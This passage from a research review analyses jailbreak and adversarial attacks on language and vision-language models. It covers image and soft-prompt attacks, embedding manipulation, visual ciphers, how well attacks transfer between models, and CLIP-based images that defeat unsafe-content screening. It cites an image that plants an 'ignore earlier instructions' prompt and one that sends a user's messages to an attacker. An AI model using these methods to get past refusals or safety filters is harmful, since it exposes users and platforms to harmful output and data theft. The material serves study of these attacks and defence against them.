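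Images therefore gave much finer control over the output, but breaking a refusal did not require it. This fits the idea that refusals are fragile whatever the input, and also supports Qi and colleagues' narrower point that images are easier to optimise. The comparison somewhat favours images, because Bailey and colleagues allowed only 32 text tokens, believing that LLaVA turns an image into 32 soft tokens. LLaVA's encoder uses patches 14 pixels wide, so an image 224 pixels square actually gives 256 soft tokens.

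### Text attacks on defended models

By late 2025, text attacks were also defeating models with extra protection. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences, most of which had originally been reported to keep attack success rates near zero. They adapted their attacks to each defence, with no tight limit on computation, and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

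Most of these defences were meant to stop prompt injection, in which a malicious third party attacks through planted text. Two were aimed at jailbreaks, namely RPO, which adds optimised protective text to the prompt, and Circuit Breakers, a form of safety training. An attack based on reinforcement learning succeeded on 98% of harmful requests against RPO and on all of them against Circuit Breakers. In this attack, a second language model proposes prompts, each prompt is scored, and the model is trained to propose more of the kind that scored well.

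The successful prompts were mostly readable. One that beat RPO presented the request as research for a spy thriller. Nasr and colleagues also ran a competition with more than 500 human participants, who together defeated every defence they faced. An automated search succeeded 69% of the time on a subset of the same tasks.

Gradients played a small part. A gradient-based attack reached 96% against RPO, but Nasr and colleagues considered such attacks on text unreliable and recommended searching over whole prompts instead. They added that even their best automated attacks were less reliable than PGD is on images. So aligned models do have harmful text inputs, as the conjecture predicted, but nobody has an equally reliable method for finding them.

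It is also unclear how far a persuasive story and a patch of optimised noise exploit the same flaw, because the story changes what the request appears to mean, while the noise means nothing to a human reader. GCG is a closer comparison to the image attacks, since its suffixes are mostly gibberish and it minimises the same kind of loss.

### An image as a soft prompt

Prompt tuning, which inspired Qi and colleagues' image attack, optimises a few soft tokens placed in front of a model's input. Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021) introduced the method in *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*. They found it worked about as well as retraining all the weights in the largest models they tried, which had about 11 billion parameters. A soft prompt of five vectors for a model of that size has only about 20,000 numbers.

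Qi and colleagues wrote that their image attack is technically the same procedure as adjusting soft tokens directly, except that the attacker adjusts them through the image's pixels.

Bailey and colleagues tested how far the likeness goes by training images to imitate a written prompt. The prompt told the model to ignore earlier instructions and to remember that the Eiffel Tower is now in Rome. If $M(v, c)$ stands for the model's output probabilities given image $v$ and user message $c$, they searched for an image $\hat{v}$ such that

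$$M(\hat{v}, c) \approx M(v_0, p + c)$$

for a large collection of messages $c$, where $v_0$ is an ordinary image and $p + c$ is the message with the written prompt in front. Most of the messages had nothing to do with Paris. Bailey and colleagues matched the full set of probabilities and not just the chosen words, because the prompt leaves the wording of most answers unchanged but shifts the probabilities slightly.

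They then asked 20 questions whose answers depend on where the tower stands. With the written prompt, all 20 answers placed it in Rome. With the best image, 17 answers (85%) did, and with an ordinary image, none did. The model also drew conclusions the prompt had not mentioned, such as that the river beside the tower is the Tiber. Tighter limits on the perturbation lowered the rate to 40% at ε = 32/255 and 10% at ε = 16/255. This attack was therefore harder than a jailbreak, for which ε = 8/255 was enough.

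Bailey and colleagues also tried to make an image whose soft tokens lay close to the embeddings of the written prompt, but they could not get close enough to affect the model's behaviour. An earlier team had the same problem. So a successful image produces soft tokens that differ from the prompt's embeddings but have nearly the same effect on the model.

### Attacks on the embeddings themselves

An attacker who runs an open-weight model can leave out the image and optimise the soft tokens directly. This tests the language model alone, because no encoder is involved. In *Soft Prompt Threats*, Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues (2024) placed 1, 5 or 20 adjustable vectors after a harmful request. They started from the embedding of an exclamation mark and took 200 steps along the sign of the gradient, moving each number by 0.001 per step. They set no perturbation budget and again used a compliant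 opening phrase as the target.

They attacked four language models. The two that are informative here, Llama-2-Chat and Vicuna, are chat models with some training to refuse. The others were a base version of Mistral, which has had no safety training, and LlamaGuard, which classifies text as safe or unsafe.

Schwinn and colleagues counted a reply as a success if it contained no phrase from a list of refusal phrases, and reported the results in two ways. The lenient measure checks the reply at every tenth step and counts the request as a success if any of those 20 replies passes. The stricter measure checks only one reply. For an attack made for one request, this is the reply at the first step where the model gives the target phrase, and for a universal attack it is the reply at the last step. The table gives both measures as percentages.

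| Model and attack | 1 vector, any reply | 1 vector, single reply | 20 vectors, any reply | 20 vectors, single reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-Chat, one attack per request | 89.4 | 53.8 | 100 | 68.5 |
| Llama-2-Chat, universal | 99.6 | 79.4 | 98.3 | 95.6 |
| Vicuna, one attack per request | 99.4 | 93.7 | 97.9 | 93.3 |
| Vicuna, universal | 98.1 | 85.4 | 97.7 | 71.2 |

The choice of measure matters most in the first row. Counting a request as a success if any of twenty replies passes is generous, since about 88% of requests would succeed even if each reply had only an independent 10% chance. The paper's main text also gives 100% where its own table has 89.4%. Even so, the stricter figure of 53.8% means that a single vector in the right place overcame about half of Llama-2-Chat's refusals. The universal attack also worked on new requests, as one vector optimised on a quarter of the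 520 requests succeeded on 89.7% of the rest at its last step.

Two details make these numbers less certain. According to the appendix, the model generated its text after the request, the attack and the target phrase. If this is literally true, the model began from a compliant opening it had not written, which can weaken refusals on its own. The test for refusal phrases is also crude. On Vicuna, nearly every attack passed it, yet automatic toxicity scores did not differ significantly between attacked and ordinary replies. Those scores detect mainly explicit language, so they would miss a calmly worded harmful answer. On Llama-2-Chat, the attacks did raise toxicity scores significantly.

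Schwinn and colleagues also compared the attack with fine-tuning, which removes safety training by changing the weights. After 50 steps of fine-tuning on 100 harmful conversations, Llama-2-Chat complied with 88.8% of the test requests. A universal embedding attack reached that level after 30 steps and 93.6% after 90, using a quarter of the memory and no examples of harmful text beyond the opening phrases. When they made a separate attack for each request, the model produced the target phrase after nine steps on average, whereas GCG takes hundreds of thousands of model runs. For someone who already has the weights, embedding attacks are therefore an alternative to retraining that needs few resources.

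A second set of experiments used a version of Llama-2 trained to forget the Harry Potter books. It answered 3.6% of 55 questions about them correctly, compared with 34.5% for the original model. With a universal embedding attack, the right answer appeared in at least one reply for 30.9% of the questions. Much of that gain came from repeated attempts, since sampling 100 ordinary replies per question reached 27.8% without an attack. The model had kept knowledge that its usual answers no longer showed, and the same may be true of harmful knowledge in a model that refuses.

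### Refusing and understanding can come apart

Two 2025 studies altered the embeddings of the request's own words instead of adding new vectors. In *Embedding Poisoning*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) shifted just one of the 4,096 numbers in each token's embedding, in steps of 0.005, and recorded how Llama-2-Chat's replies to ten harmful requests changed. The model refused when the shifts were small, and wrote about something else or produced nonsense when they were large. At intermediate sizes, it often answered the request.

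The pattern was much the same for ten randomly chosen dimensions, so finding the range took no gradients. Yuan and colleagues used this to build an attack that searches for the right size of shift for each request, and it succeeded 96% of the time on six models. This is more direct evidence of a weakness in the language model than any image attack provides, because the refusal disappears before the meaning does, when only one number per word has changed.

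Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Circumventing Safety Alignment in Large Language Models Through Embedding Space Toxicity Attenuation*, looked for the part of an embedding that triggers refusal. They filled in the blank in "Write a tutorial on how to make a ..." with 50 words that made Llama-2-Chat refuse, such as "bomb", and 50 that did not, such as "cake". After they reduced the embeddings to 50 dimensions, a flat boundary separated the two groups with 97.5% accuracy. This is less impressive than it sounds, because 100 points in 50 dimensions have a slightly better than even chance of being perfectly separable even when they are labeled at random. The attack they built on this boundary, which weakens the features that mark a word as harmful, is better evidence. It succeeded on an average of 89% of requests across five models.

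### What a soft prompt can and cannot elicit

Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023) worked out some limits of soft prompts in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?* Their argument concerns attention, the mechanism by which each position in a language model gathers information from the others. For one attention head, the output at position $i$ is a weighted average

$$t_i = \sum_j A_{ij} W_V x_j$$

where $x_j$ is the vector at position $j$, $W_V$ is a learned matrix and the weights $A_{ij}$ add up to 1. If the attacker adds one soft token $s$ and position $i$ gives it a share $\alpha_i$ of its attention, the output becomes

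$$t'_i = \alpha_i W_V s + (1 - \alpha_i)\, t_i$$

The soft token pushes the head's output at every position in the same direction, $W_V s$, and scales down the contribution from the original words. It can't change how position $i$ divides its remaining attention among those words, so a word that received twice as much weight as another still does. Later layers receive altered inputs, so their attention can change, but Petrov and colleagues argued that the constraint remains severe in practice.

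They illustrated this with small models. One that had learned only to sort numbers in ascending order could not be made to sort them in descending order by soft prompts, which are vectors placed in front of the input. Another had learned several tasks, and soft prompts could select any one of them. Soft prompts could thus bring out a skill the model already had but were poor at creating one that needed a new pattern of attention. This finding applies to ordinary trained models and does not hold for every possible transformer. In 2024 Petrov, Torr and Bibi showed that one can construct a transformer that a prefix can steer to behave like almost any function.

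Within these limits, soft prompts are more powerful than text. Petrov and colleagues described a transformer that can be made to produce any output sequence of a given length by changing a single soft token. Changing a single ordinary token can produce at most as many different outputs as there are words in the vocabulary.

Jailbreaking is one of the easier cases because safety training leaves the model able to write harmful text. An attacker only needs to restore an old behaviour, and a push in a fixed direction may be enough to do that. The theory gives no reason to expect that an image could teach a model a dangerous skill it lacks.

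### How much of the space an image can reach

An attacker who works through an image has less freedom than one who writes the soft tokens directly. In MiniGPT-4, for example, the encoder condenses any picture into 32 vectors of 768 numbers each. In the 13-billion-parameter version, the projector, a single linear layer $y = Wx + b$, maps each vector to the 5,120 numbers that Vicuna expects. Because the layer is linear, its outputs all lie in a flat slice of at most 768 dimensions within the 5,120-dimensional space.

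The totals for one picture are

$$32 \times 768 = 24{,}576 \quad \text{out of} \quad 32 \times 5{,}120 = 163{,}840$$

An image can therefore reach at most 15% of the dimensions open to a direct attack on the same positions. It probably can't reach every point within those dimensions either, because the encoder has to produce the 768 numbers from a valid image. An image almost certainly couldn't produce a soft prompt chosen at random from the full space.

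The limit also applies to the pixels, because the picture's 150,528 colour values feed into only 24,576 numbers. For any given picture, there are at least 125,952 independent ways to change the pixels very slightly without changing the soft tokens.

Yet 24,576 dimensions is six times the 4,096 that Schwinn and colleagues had in their one-vector attack on the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2-Chat. An attack only needs the slice to contain vectors that break refusals, and the successful image attacks on MiniGPT-4 show that it does. The narrowing may also help explain why Bailey and colleagues could not push an image's soft tokens close to the embeddings of written words. LLaVA's projector has a similar shape, from 1,024 numbers to 5,120 in the model they used, and there is no reason for the embeddings of particular words to lie inside its slice.

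The proportion varies between models. In Gemma 4 E4B, the projector maps 768 numbers to 2,560, so an image can reach at most 30% of the dimensions at each position it occupies. Across 280 soft tokens, that comes to 215,040 dimensions, almost nine times as many as in MiniGPT-4.

### Why a working vector rarely becomes a working text

Harmful vectors are easy to find, but the attack usually fails when each one is replaced with the nearest real token. The clearest study of the reason is *One Token Embedding Is Enough to Deadlock Your Large Reasoning Model* (2025), which was not about jailbreaks. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues optimised a single vector that makes a model keep writing words such as "Wait" and "But" after each step of its reasoning, so that it never reaches an answer. On 50 school mathematics problems, the model ran to the 4,000-token limit every time under attack, compared with 2%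 of the time without it. When they replaced the vector with the closest token embedding, the attack's loss returned to roughly its level before the search.

They looked for the cause in three ways:

- They made two working vectors and tested points on the straight line between them. The loss stayed low near both ends, so each vector could tolerate a small displacement. When they replaced each of those points with its nearest token, the loss was high all along the line, including at the ends.
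- They added random noise to the vector during the search, to make it less sensitive. The search still worked with noise ten times the typical size of the numbers in the embedding table, but the vector it found failed as before once a real token took its place.
- They moved the vector to the nearest token every 300 steps and then continued the search. Each time the loss jumped and then recovered, and the jumps did not get smaller.

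Zhang and colleagues concluded that the distance to the nearest token is larger than the displacement the attack can tolerate. The noise result suggests that direction matters as well as distance. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, random noise is almost perpendicular to any particular direction, so it barely changes the component that makes the attack work. Replacing the vector with a token can remove that component. Zhang and colleagues didn't test this explanation. To get around the problem, they overwrote a rare token's row in the embedding table with the vector, which requires giving the victim an altered model.

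The result helps to explain the text attacks of 2023. PEZ and GBDA both search over continuous values and then must convert them to real tokens, and in tests by Zou and colleagues neither made a model output a single exact target string. GCG avoids this problem by measuring the loss on real tokens at every step. A vulnerability to soft prompts therefore does not lead directly to a text attack. Both kinds of attack may exploit the same fragile refusals, but they need different search methods, and a model could in principle resist one but not the other.

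### Weaknesses in the encoder

*Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* is evidence that the language model is not the only fragile part. Its attacks compute gradients only through the vision encoder, which has between 1.6% and 18% of the parameters in the four models tested. Attacks that ignore the language model should achieve little if it were the only weakness.

Encoders are fragile in their own right, though to very different degrees. Attacks meant only to make the model describe a picture wrongly succeeded between 93% and 99.8% of the time, even at the smallest budget, about 13 of the 255 colour levels. Making the model describe a particular unrelated picture instead was much harder. It worked at most 2% of the time on Phi-3.5-Vision, but almost half the time on Granite-Vision.

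These are errors of perception rather than failures to refuse, though an attacker might use one to cause the other. In *Jailbreak in Pieces* (2024), Shayegani, Dong and Abu-Ghazaleh used only the encoder to make a harmless-looking picture register as harmful content, then paired it with a neutral written question about what the picture shows. The language model had to refuse based on the picture's content, and often it did not. The encoder carries the harmful content into the model, but the failure to refuse still occurs in the language model.

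### Jailbreaks made from ordinary pictures

Some visual jailbreaks use no optimised pixels. *Jailbreaking Vision-Language Models Through the Visual Modality* (Azulay, Dubiński et al., 2026) tests four of this kind on six models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Alibaba. One of them, the visual cipher, replaces each word of a harmful request with a coloured symbol. The model receives one picture with the symbols in order and another that lists their meanings, along with a written prompt telling it to decode the message and carry it out. A text version replaces the words with invented ones such as "Brimova" and defines them in a written list.

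The table compares the visual cipher and another method, the riddle, with their text versions. The riddles use analogies to hint at the words missing from a request that otherwise looks harmless. For the cipher, the table gives the percentage of requests for which at least one of five attempts succeeded. A riddle counted as a success if any of the tested combinations worked.

| Model | Cipher, text | Cipher, pictures | Riddle, text | Riddle, pictures |
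|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10.7 | 40.9 | 39.6 | 13.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.7 | 8.2 | 24.5 | 13.2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89.3 | 97.5 | 67.9 | 52.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 15.1 | 14.5 | not reported | 6.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 84.9 | 87.4 | 62.3 | 38.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 86.8 | 86.2 | 51.6 | 29.6 |

The most striking result came from the cipher on Claude Haiku 4.5, where pictures succeeded almost four times as often as text. Success rates were lower on a single attempt, at 15.1% for pictures and 4.4% for text, but the ratio was similar. Azulay and colleagues interpret this as a gap in safety training, in which the model learned to recognise harmful requests in writing but not always in pictures. Gradients and continuity can't explain the difference, because the pictures show plain symbols and any clear picture of them would work.

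The rest of the table does not support a general weakness to pictures. On the other five models, the text and visual ciphers differed by no more than about eight points, and text riddles worked better than visual ones wherever both were reported. Even on Claude Haiku 4.5, the text riddle did almost as well as the visual cipher. Whether a model refuses seems to depend on whether its training covered the way a request is disguised, and training missed some disguises in both text and pictures.

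A failed attack does not always mean the model is safe. Many visual attacks failed because the model misread the puzzle, which happened more often with picture puzzles than with written ones. Azulay and colleagues expect that these attacks could become more effective as models get better at understanding images.

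## The case that the danger is limited to attackers who hold the weights

An outsider attacking a closed commercial model with an optimised image has to make the image on an open model and hope that it transfers. Schaeffer and colleagues looked for images that would transfer and mostly failed. There had been good reason to expect transfer, because adversarial images had long transferred between image classifiers, and Zou and colleagues had reported that GCG suffixes made on open models worked on GPT-4, Claude 2 and Bard.

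### A search across more than 40 models

Most of the models came from Prismatic, a collection of several dozen vision-language models that combine different encoders, language models and training data. Schaeffer and colleagues used the same training code to build 18 more, pairing six language models with three kinds of encoder. This let them check whether an image transfers more easily between models that share a component.

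Each image measured 512 by 512 pixels and started from either random noise or a photograph. The search ran for 50,000 steps and summed the loss over many pairs of harmful requests and compliant replies. One set of pairs used short openings that begin with "Sure". The largest set had 48,000 pairs, with replies written by another language model. Claude 3 Opus then scored the attacked model's answers to new requests, and gave high scores only to answers that were both harmful and useful to someone with bad intentions.

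Researchers attacked 30 models one at a time, searching for an image that would jailbreak each. Every image jailbroke its own model in fewer than 500 steps but had little or no effect on any other model. This held regardless of whether the two models shared an encoder or a language model, how the image was initialized, or which set of prompt-response pairs the search used.

Safety training of the language model did not slow the attacks either. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because none of the Prismatic models had safety training after their developers added vision. Adding vision usually involves training the language model further, which can accidentally weaken its refusals.

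Schaeffer and colleagues then optimised single images against groups of eight models. Each image jailbroke all eight after about as many optimisation steps as one model had needed, but failed on every model outside the group. So the images evidently did not exploit something the eight models had in common.

Schaeffer and colleagues suggested that an image has too many adjustable values. A picture of this size has 786,432 colour values, while a GCG suffix has only 20 tokens. The search may therefore find changes that work on each of the eight models separately. If so, adding models to the group would help little, and limiting what the image may look like should help more.

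### Transfer between close relatives

Images did partly transfer between nearly identical models. Four Prismatic models shared an encoder, a language model and the projector's random starting weights. The first was trained on a single dataset, and the other three on that dataset plus one or two more. An image made for the first model raised the harmfulness score of the other three from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with about 87.5% on the first model.

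The effect faded as the model was trained further. Schaeffer and colleagues made an image to attack a model that had gone through its training data once, then tried it on later versions of the same model. After three passes through the data, the score was about 40%, not far above the 30% without an attack.

A small change in training stopped attacks from transferring between models. Some developers train the projector alone before training it together with the language model, while others train both together from the start. An image made to attack a model trained in one stage had no effect on its two-stage counterpart, although both began with identical parts. The first stage leaves the language model unchanged, so it mainly changes the projector that the second stage starts from. Schaeffer and colleagues took this as a strong sign that transfer depends on how the encoder's output enters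 the language model.

They also found a way to get strong transfer. They picked one of nine closely related models as the target and attacked one, two or all eight of the others. Success on the target rose with the number of models attacked, and with eight it was close to the highest possible score. The two-stage model was again the exception. But few attackers of a closed commercial model will have eight near-copies of it.

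Niu and colleagues (2024), in *Jailbreaking Attack against Multimodal Large Language Model*, had already reported more success, with images that transferred to several open models. Schaeffer and colleagues pointed out that this study counted any reply without a standard refusal phrase, so nonsense could count as a success, and that it gave no success rates for ordinary images. When they gave the same LLaVA model one of the study's example requests, for a fake news article about a politician, without an image, the reply was almost identical. A claim of transfer therefore means little unless the target model is also tested without the image.

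### A proof about rotated representations

Gupta and colleagues explain the failures by distinguishing two kinds of attack. A data-space attack changes an input that all models receive in the same form, such as text. A representation-space attack changes the vectors inside one model. They argue that only data-space attacks should be expected to transfer, and they prove this for a simple case.

Suppose a network turns its input $x$ into a vector $\phi(x)$ of $H$ numbers and computes its output as $f(x) = w \cdot \phi(x)$, where $w$ is a fixed vector of weights. A second network uses rotated versions of both:

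$$\tilde\phi(x) = Q^{-1}\phi(x), \qquad \tilde w = Q^{\top} w$$

Here $Q$ is a rotation, possibly combined with a reflection. The two rotations cancel when the second network multiplies its vectors together, so $\tilde f(x) = f(x)$ for every input. Any change to $x$ has the same effect on both networks, so a data-space attack transfers perfectly.

Now suppose the attacker adds a vector $\delta$ directly to the internal representation. The first network's output changes by $w \cdot \delta$ and the second's by $w \cdot (Q\delta)$. Among all vectors of a given length, the one that affects the first network most points along $w$. For that attack, the effect on the second network divided by the effect on the first is

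$$R = \frac{w \cdot (Qw)}{\lVert w \rVert^2} = \cos\theta$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between $w$ and its rotated copy. If $Q$ is a random rotation, $Qw$ points in a random direction, which in many dimensions is nearly perpendicular to $w$. The ratio is positive or negative with equal probability, so it averages zero. Its expected size, and the chance that it is at least $t$, are

$$\mathbb{E}|R| \approx \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi H}}, \qquad \Pr(|R| \ge t) \le 2\exp\!\left(-\frac{(H-1)\,t^2}{2}\right)$$

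The smallest Llama-2 model has a width of 4,096. At that width, the expected size is about 0.012, and the chance that it reaches 0.1 is below 3 in a billion. An attack that moves the first network's output by 10 would typically move the second's by about 0.12, in the wrong direction half the time.

Gupta and colleagues write that the size of the harm falls exponentially with the width, but in their formulas only the probability of a large ratio falls that fast. The expected ratio falls as one over the square root of the width, so quadrupling the width to 16,384 dimensions would only halve it, to about 0.006.

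They also state that the attack harms both networks equally if and only if $w^{\top}Q = w^{\top}$. That is the condition for every $\delta$ to have the same effect on both, but a single $\delta$ only has to satisfy $w \cdot (Q\delta) = w \cdot \delta$. This is one equation in 4,096 unknowns, and it has many solutions even when the representations do not line up. The attack along $w$ is a special case because, when $Q$ is a rotation, it affects both networks equally only if $Qw = w$.

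The same geometry could explain the groups of eight. Eight networks with randomly rotated representations have eight sensitive directions, all nearly perpendicular. An attacker who knows these directions can add them together. The sum is about 2.8 times (the square root of eight) as long as an attack on one network, and it affects each of the eight as strongly as that network's own best attack. Attacking all eight at once is therefore easy, but the same attack doesn't work on a ninth network because it has almost no component along that network's sensitive direction.

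### Tests on real networks

Gupta and colleagues trained ten image classifiers with the same design on the same small photographs, starting from different random weights. They looked for one perturbation that would make 20 pictures of one class register as another. Perturbing the pixels worked about as well, or slightly less well, on classifiers not used in the search. Perturbing an internal layer worked much less well on them, though it sometimes transferred at the first layer. As with the vision-language models, using more networks in the search did not help.

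For language models, Gupta and colleagues used soft prompts of 80 vectors. They sorted eight models into three groups by width, since a vector of 4,096 numbers only fits a model of that width. Soft prompts made on one model had almost no effect on the others in its group. Results on the attacked models varied widely across five repeated runs, which the researchers say limits what they can conclude.

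Soft prompts did transfer consistently between models with a common origin. The researchers fine-tuned a three-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on three datasets, saving a copy every 200 steps up to 800, which gave 13 models including the original. Many soft prompts made for one of these models worked just as well on another.

To see why, they gave pairs of models the same 100 texts and compared the internal vectors. The average cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones, was above 0.9 between the fine-tuned models and below 0.05 between independent ones. They also measured centered kernel alignment (CKA), which compares how the 100 vectors are arranged relative to each other. CKA was above 0.99 for the fine-tuned models, but it also reached 0.99 for some independent pairs.

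CKA does not change when all of one model's vectors are rotated together, so two models can have a CKA near 1 and a cosine similarity near 0, as in the proof. In these experiments, cosine similarity separated the pairs that allowed transfer from those that didn't, but CKA alone did not.

Gupta and colleagues next attacked 16 of the Prismatic models through text. They optimised GCG suffixes against two models at a time and tried the suffixes on the other 14. Within a single attack, success ranged from 0% to 100% across the target models, and tended to be higher on those that shared a language model with the two used for optimisation. Because they supplied no images, this was close to testing text transfer between ordinary language models, some from the same family. Even so, the suffixes transferred better than Schaeffer and colleagues' images, which had failed even between models with the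 same language model.

In a last experiment, Gupta and colleagues compared the soft tokens that different models' projectors produced for the same 100 pictures. No two models produced similar soft tokens, although models with a common language model had similar representations again by its final layer. When the researchers left out the encoder and projector and optimised the soft tokens directly, the attacks transferred. They concluded that the projector stops image jailbreaks from transferring, which fits the failure on the two-stage model. An attacker can't use soft-token attacks against someone else's product, however, because customers can upload pictures but not soft tokens.

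### Whether pixels count as representations

The proof does not settle the matter for images, because every model receives a picture in the same form, as the input $x$ in the notation above, and passes it through its own encoder. If two vision-language models computed the same function with rotated representations, every image jailbreak would transfer between them. The transfer failures that Schaeffer and colleagues found show that the models compute different functions on these pictures, whereas the proof assumes that they compute the same one.

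Gupta and colleagues class images as representations because the language model has learned from text, and a picture reaches it as a disturbance of its internal vectors, which they compare to a brain implant. This is a fair description of the language model's side, but text also reaches each model as vectors specific to that model, since every model has its own embedding table. Text attacks can still transfer because all the models have learned from similar text how to treat the same sequences of words.

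Text and images then differ only in degree. Encoders also learn from large collections of captioned photographs, so two models will usually interpret a photograph of a dog similarly, but nothing in their training makes them do the same for a square of coloured static. On this view, the more an image attack relies on content that many models recognise, the better it should transfer.

Image jailbreaks also transferred poorly between versions of Chameleon, a different kind of model from those Gupta and colleagues tested. Chameleon models turn pictures into discrete tokens instead of using a projector, so the projector cannot be the only obstacle to transfer.

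### Fragile images

Lin, Paren and colleagues (2025), in *FORCE*, measured how small a change makes an ordinary image jailbreak fail. They attacked LLaVA-1.5-7B using PGD with ε = 32/255, then changed either the image or the model's weights. A further change of 0.03 in the pixel values, about eight levels out of 255, was enough to break the attack if it went in the worst direction. So was a change of 0.0002 in the weights. A different model has very different weights, which helps explain why such an image fails there.

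They also mixed the model's internal vectors for the adversarial image with those for a natural one. In layer 31, near the output, the attack still worked when the natural image's vectors made up 40% of the mix. In layer 11, it worked only when the adversarial vectors made up more than 90%. The attack therefore depended most on exact values in the early layers.

The attack relied more on fine detail as the search went on. Lin and colleagues split the image into ten frequency bands, from broad shapes to fine texture, and removed one at a time. After 150 to 250 steps, the attack depended mainly on the broad shapes. By step 750, removing the third-finest band stopped it. A longer search evidently lowers the loss by using texture that matters to one model and has little to do with what the picture shows.

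Lin and colleagues changed the search to favour less sensitive solutions and to weaken the fine bands. On AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, this raised the success rate from 35% to 44% on LLaVA-1.6, from 30% to 36% on Idefics3 and from 26% to 28% on InstructBLIP. The gains are modest, and some of the successes are probably requests the model would have answered anyway.

### UltraBreak

*Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* went further in February 2026 with UltraBreak, an attack that makes one image for all requests using a single open model, Qwen2-VL-7B, and 50 harmful requests. At every step the software randomly shifts, rotates and rescales the image, so only patterns that survive these changes are useful. A penalty on differences between neighbouring pixels discourages fine noise. The objective also rewards replies that are close in meaning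 to the target, not just those that match its exact words.

These constraints made letter-like shapes appear in the image. The paper attributes this to vision-language models learning to read text in pictures, which makes such shapes meaningful to many of them. One would expect this if attacks transfer between models through recognisable content.

UltraBreak does transfer a jailbreak. A separate classifier judged whether each reply carried out the harmful request. The attack also adds a written instruction to the request, telling the model to list steps and begin with a set phrase, so the instruction has to be tested alone. The table gives success rates on AdvBench in per cent.

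| Model | No attack | Written instruction only | Instruction and image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B (used to make the image) | 0.4 | 10.2 | 72.7 |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 1.9 | 10.4 | 71.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.0 | 0.4 | 35.8 |
| GLM-4.1V-9B | 2.1 | 2.1 | 30.0 |
| LLaVA-1.6-Mistral | 21.3 | 91.2 | 92.9 |

The image contributed almost nothing on LLaVA, where the written instruction alone succeeded 91% of the time. On the next three models from the bottom, the image accounted for most of the effect. GLM is the most informative case, because it comes from a different developer and the instruction alone had no effect on it. However, GLM's answers were less useful, averaging 0.19 on a scale from 0 to 1 for how specific and convincing a reply is, compared with 0.55 for Qwen-VL-Chat.

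The paper also repeated the search without constraining the image. The success rate was still 63% on the attacked model, but only 2% on Qwen2.5-VL and 9% on GLM. An earlier attack that optimises an image and a text suffix together succeeded 70% of the time on the attacked model and 5% on average on the others. So ordinary methods do reproduce the failures to transfer that Schaeffer and colleagues reported, and constraining the image partly overcomes them, as they had thought it might.

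Results were weaker on commercial models. On a set of requests that excluded the most harmful ones, the success rate rose from 26% to 39% on GPT-4.1-nano, from 28% to 42% on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and from 6% to 16% on Claude 3 Haiku. These are small, inexpensive models, and the comparison does not separate the effect of the image from that of the written instruction. Larger models from 2025 showed no clear effect. The success rate rose from 24% to 26% on GPT-5 and fell from 30% to 20% on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

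The paper attributes this to the attacked model being much smaller than GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5. In tests on Qwen models, transfer generally improved when the attacked model was larger and declined when the target was larger. An attacker with a bigger open model might therefore do better. Larger commercial models also have more safety training, and the experiments don't separate its effect from that of size.

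### False descriptions transfer better

Many reports of transfer concern false descriptions of a picture and not jailbreaks.

Gupta and colleagues discuss why some earlier visual attacks transferred. *Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Black-Box Vision-Language Models* (Hu, Yu and colleagues, May 2025) is one of their examples. They distinguish it from their own work because its attacks are targeted, meaning aimed at one chosen result, and not universal. It therefore does not contradict the finding that universal jailbreak images rarely transfer. Gupta and colleagues add that nobody yet knows which of these differences matters most.

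Attacks of this kind usually compute the image using CLIP, an open encoder that learned to match pictures with captions, and no language model. In *SGHA-Attack*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) start from a caption that the attacker wants the model to produce, generate several pictures that fit it, and adjust the adversarial image so that its encoding resembles theirs at several layers of the encoder. Using several pictures keeps the attack from depending on the details of one. They report that open and commercial models then produce the chosen caption more often than under earlier attacks.

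The strongest results come from *One Attack to Fool Them All* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, September 2026), which tested 24 models, ten of them commercial or otherwise at the frontier. For each pair of pictures, the researchers altered the first so that three CLIP encoders would represent it like the second. They kept the change within ε = 16/255 and never queried the target models during the search. One image took about four minutes on one graphics card.

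To measure success, they had the target model describe both the altered picture and the one it was meant to resemble. Another language model scored the similarity of the two descriptions from 0 to 1, and a score above 0.5 counted as a success. The attack succeeded 77% of the time on GPT-5.4, 82% on Claude 4.6 and 81% on Gemini 3.1, and averaged 77% over the ten frontier models. With half the perturbation budget, it averaged 48% over six of them.

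The effect also extended from captions to question answering. When Nie and colleagues asked six models questions about the original pictures, accuracy fell from 61% to 16%. Letting a model reason longer before answering did not reliably protect it. On GPT-5.5, the attack's success rate was 64% with no reasoning and 70% with a high level of reasoning.

A false description can still defeat a safety measure. Nie and colleagues asked models to check whether pictures contained violence, sexual content, illegal activity or shocking material. The attack reduced the detection rate for unsafe pictures from 76% to 9% for GPT-5.5 and from 66% to 1% for Claude Opus 4.8. A website screening uploads with such a model would let most of these pictures through, and the attacker would need only public encoders. An attacker might also use this method to hide a harmful subject in a harmless-looking picture and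 then ask about it, as Shayegani and colleagues did with open models. Nie and colleagues did not test that.

These results show that an attacker can control what a model perceives without having its weights, which rules out the broadest version of the third position. They are also evidence against treating all pixel attacks as representation-space attacks. Nie and colleagues found that the later layers of a CLIP encoder resemble those of the encoders in the models they attacked. An attack that changes a picture's meaning can rely on that resemblance, whereas most jailbreak images rely on patterns that affect only one model. The third position still fits the evidence on universal jailbreak images from the largest commercial models on which UltraBreak was tested.

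### Who holds the weights

A malicious user of an open model gains little from an adversarial image, because they hold the weights and can optimise soft prompts directly or fine-tune the model to stop refusing.

The image matters more when the attacker and the user are different people. Many companies build products on open models, so a third party can compute an attack on the public weights and place the image where the product will read it. If the company has left the model unchanged, the attacker has white-box access to it. Bailey and colleagues made an image that causes a model to send a user's messages to an attacker, which would be a threat of this kind.

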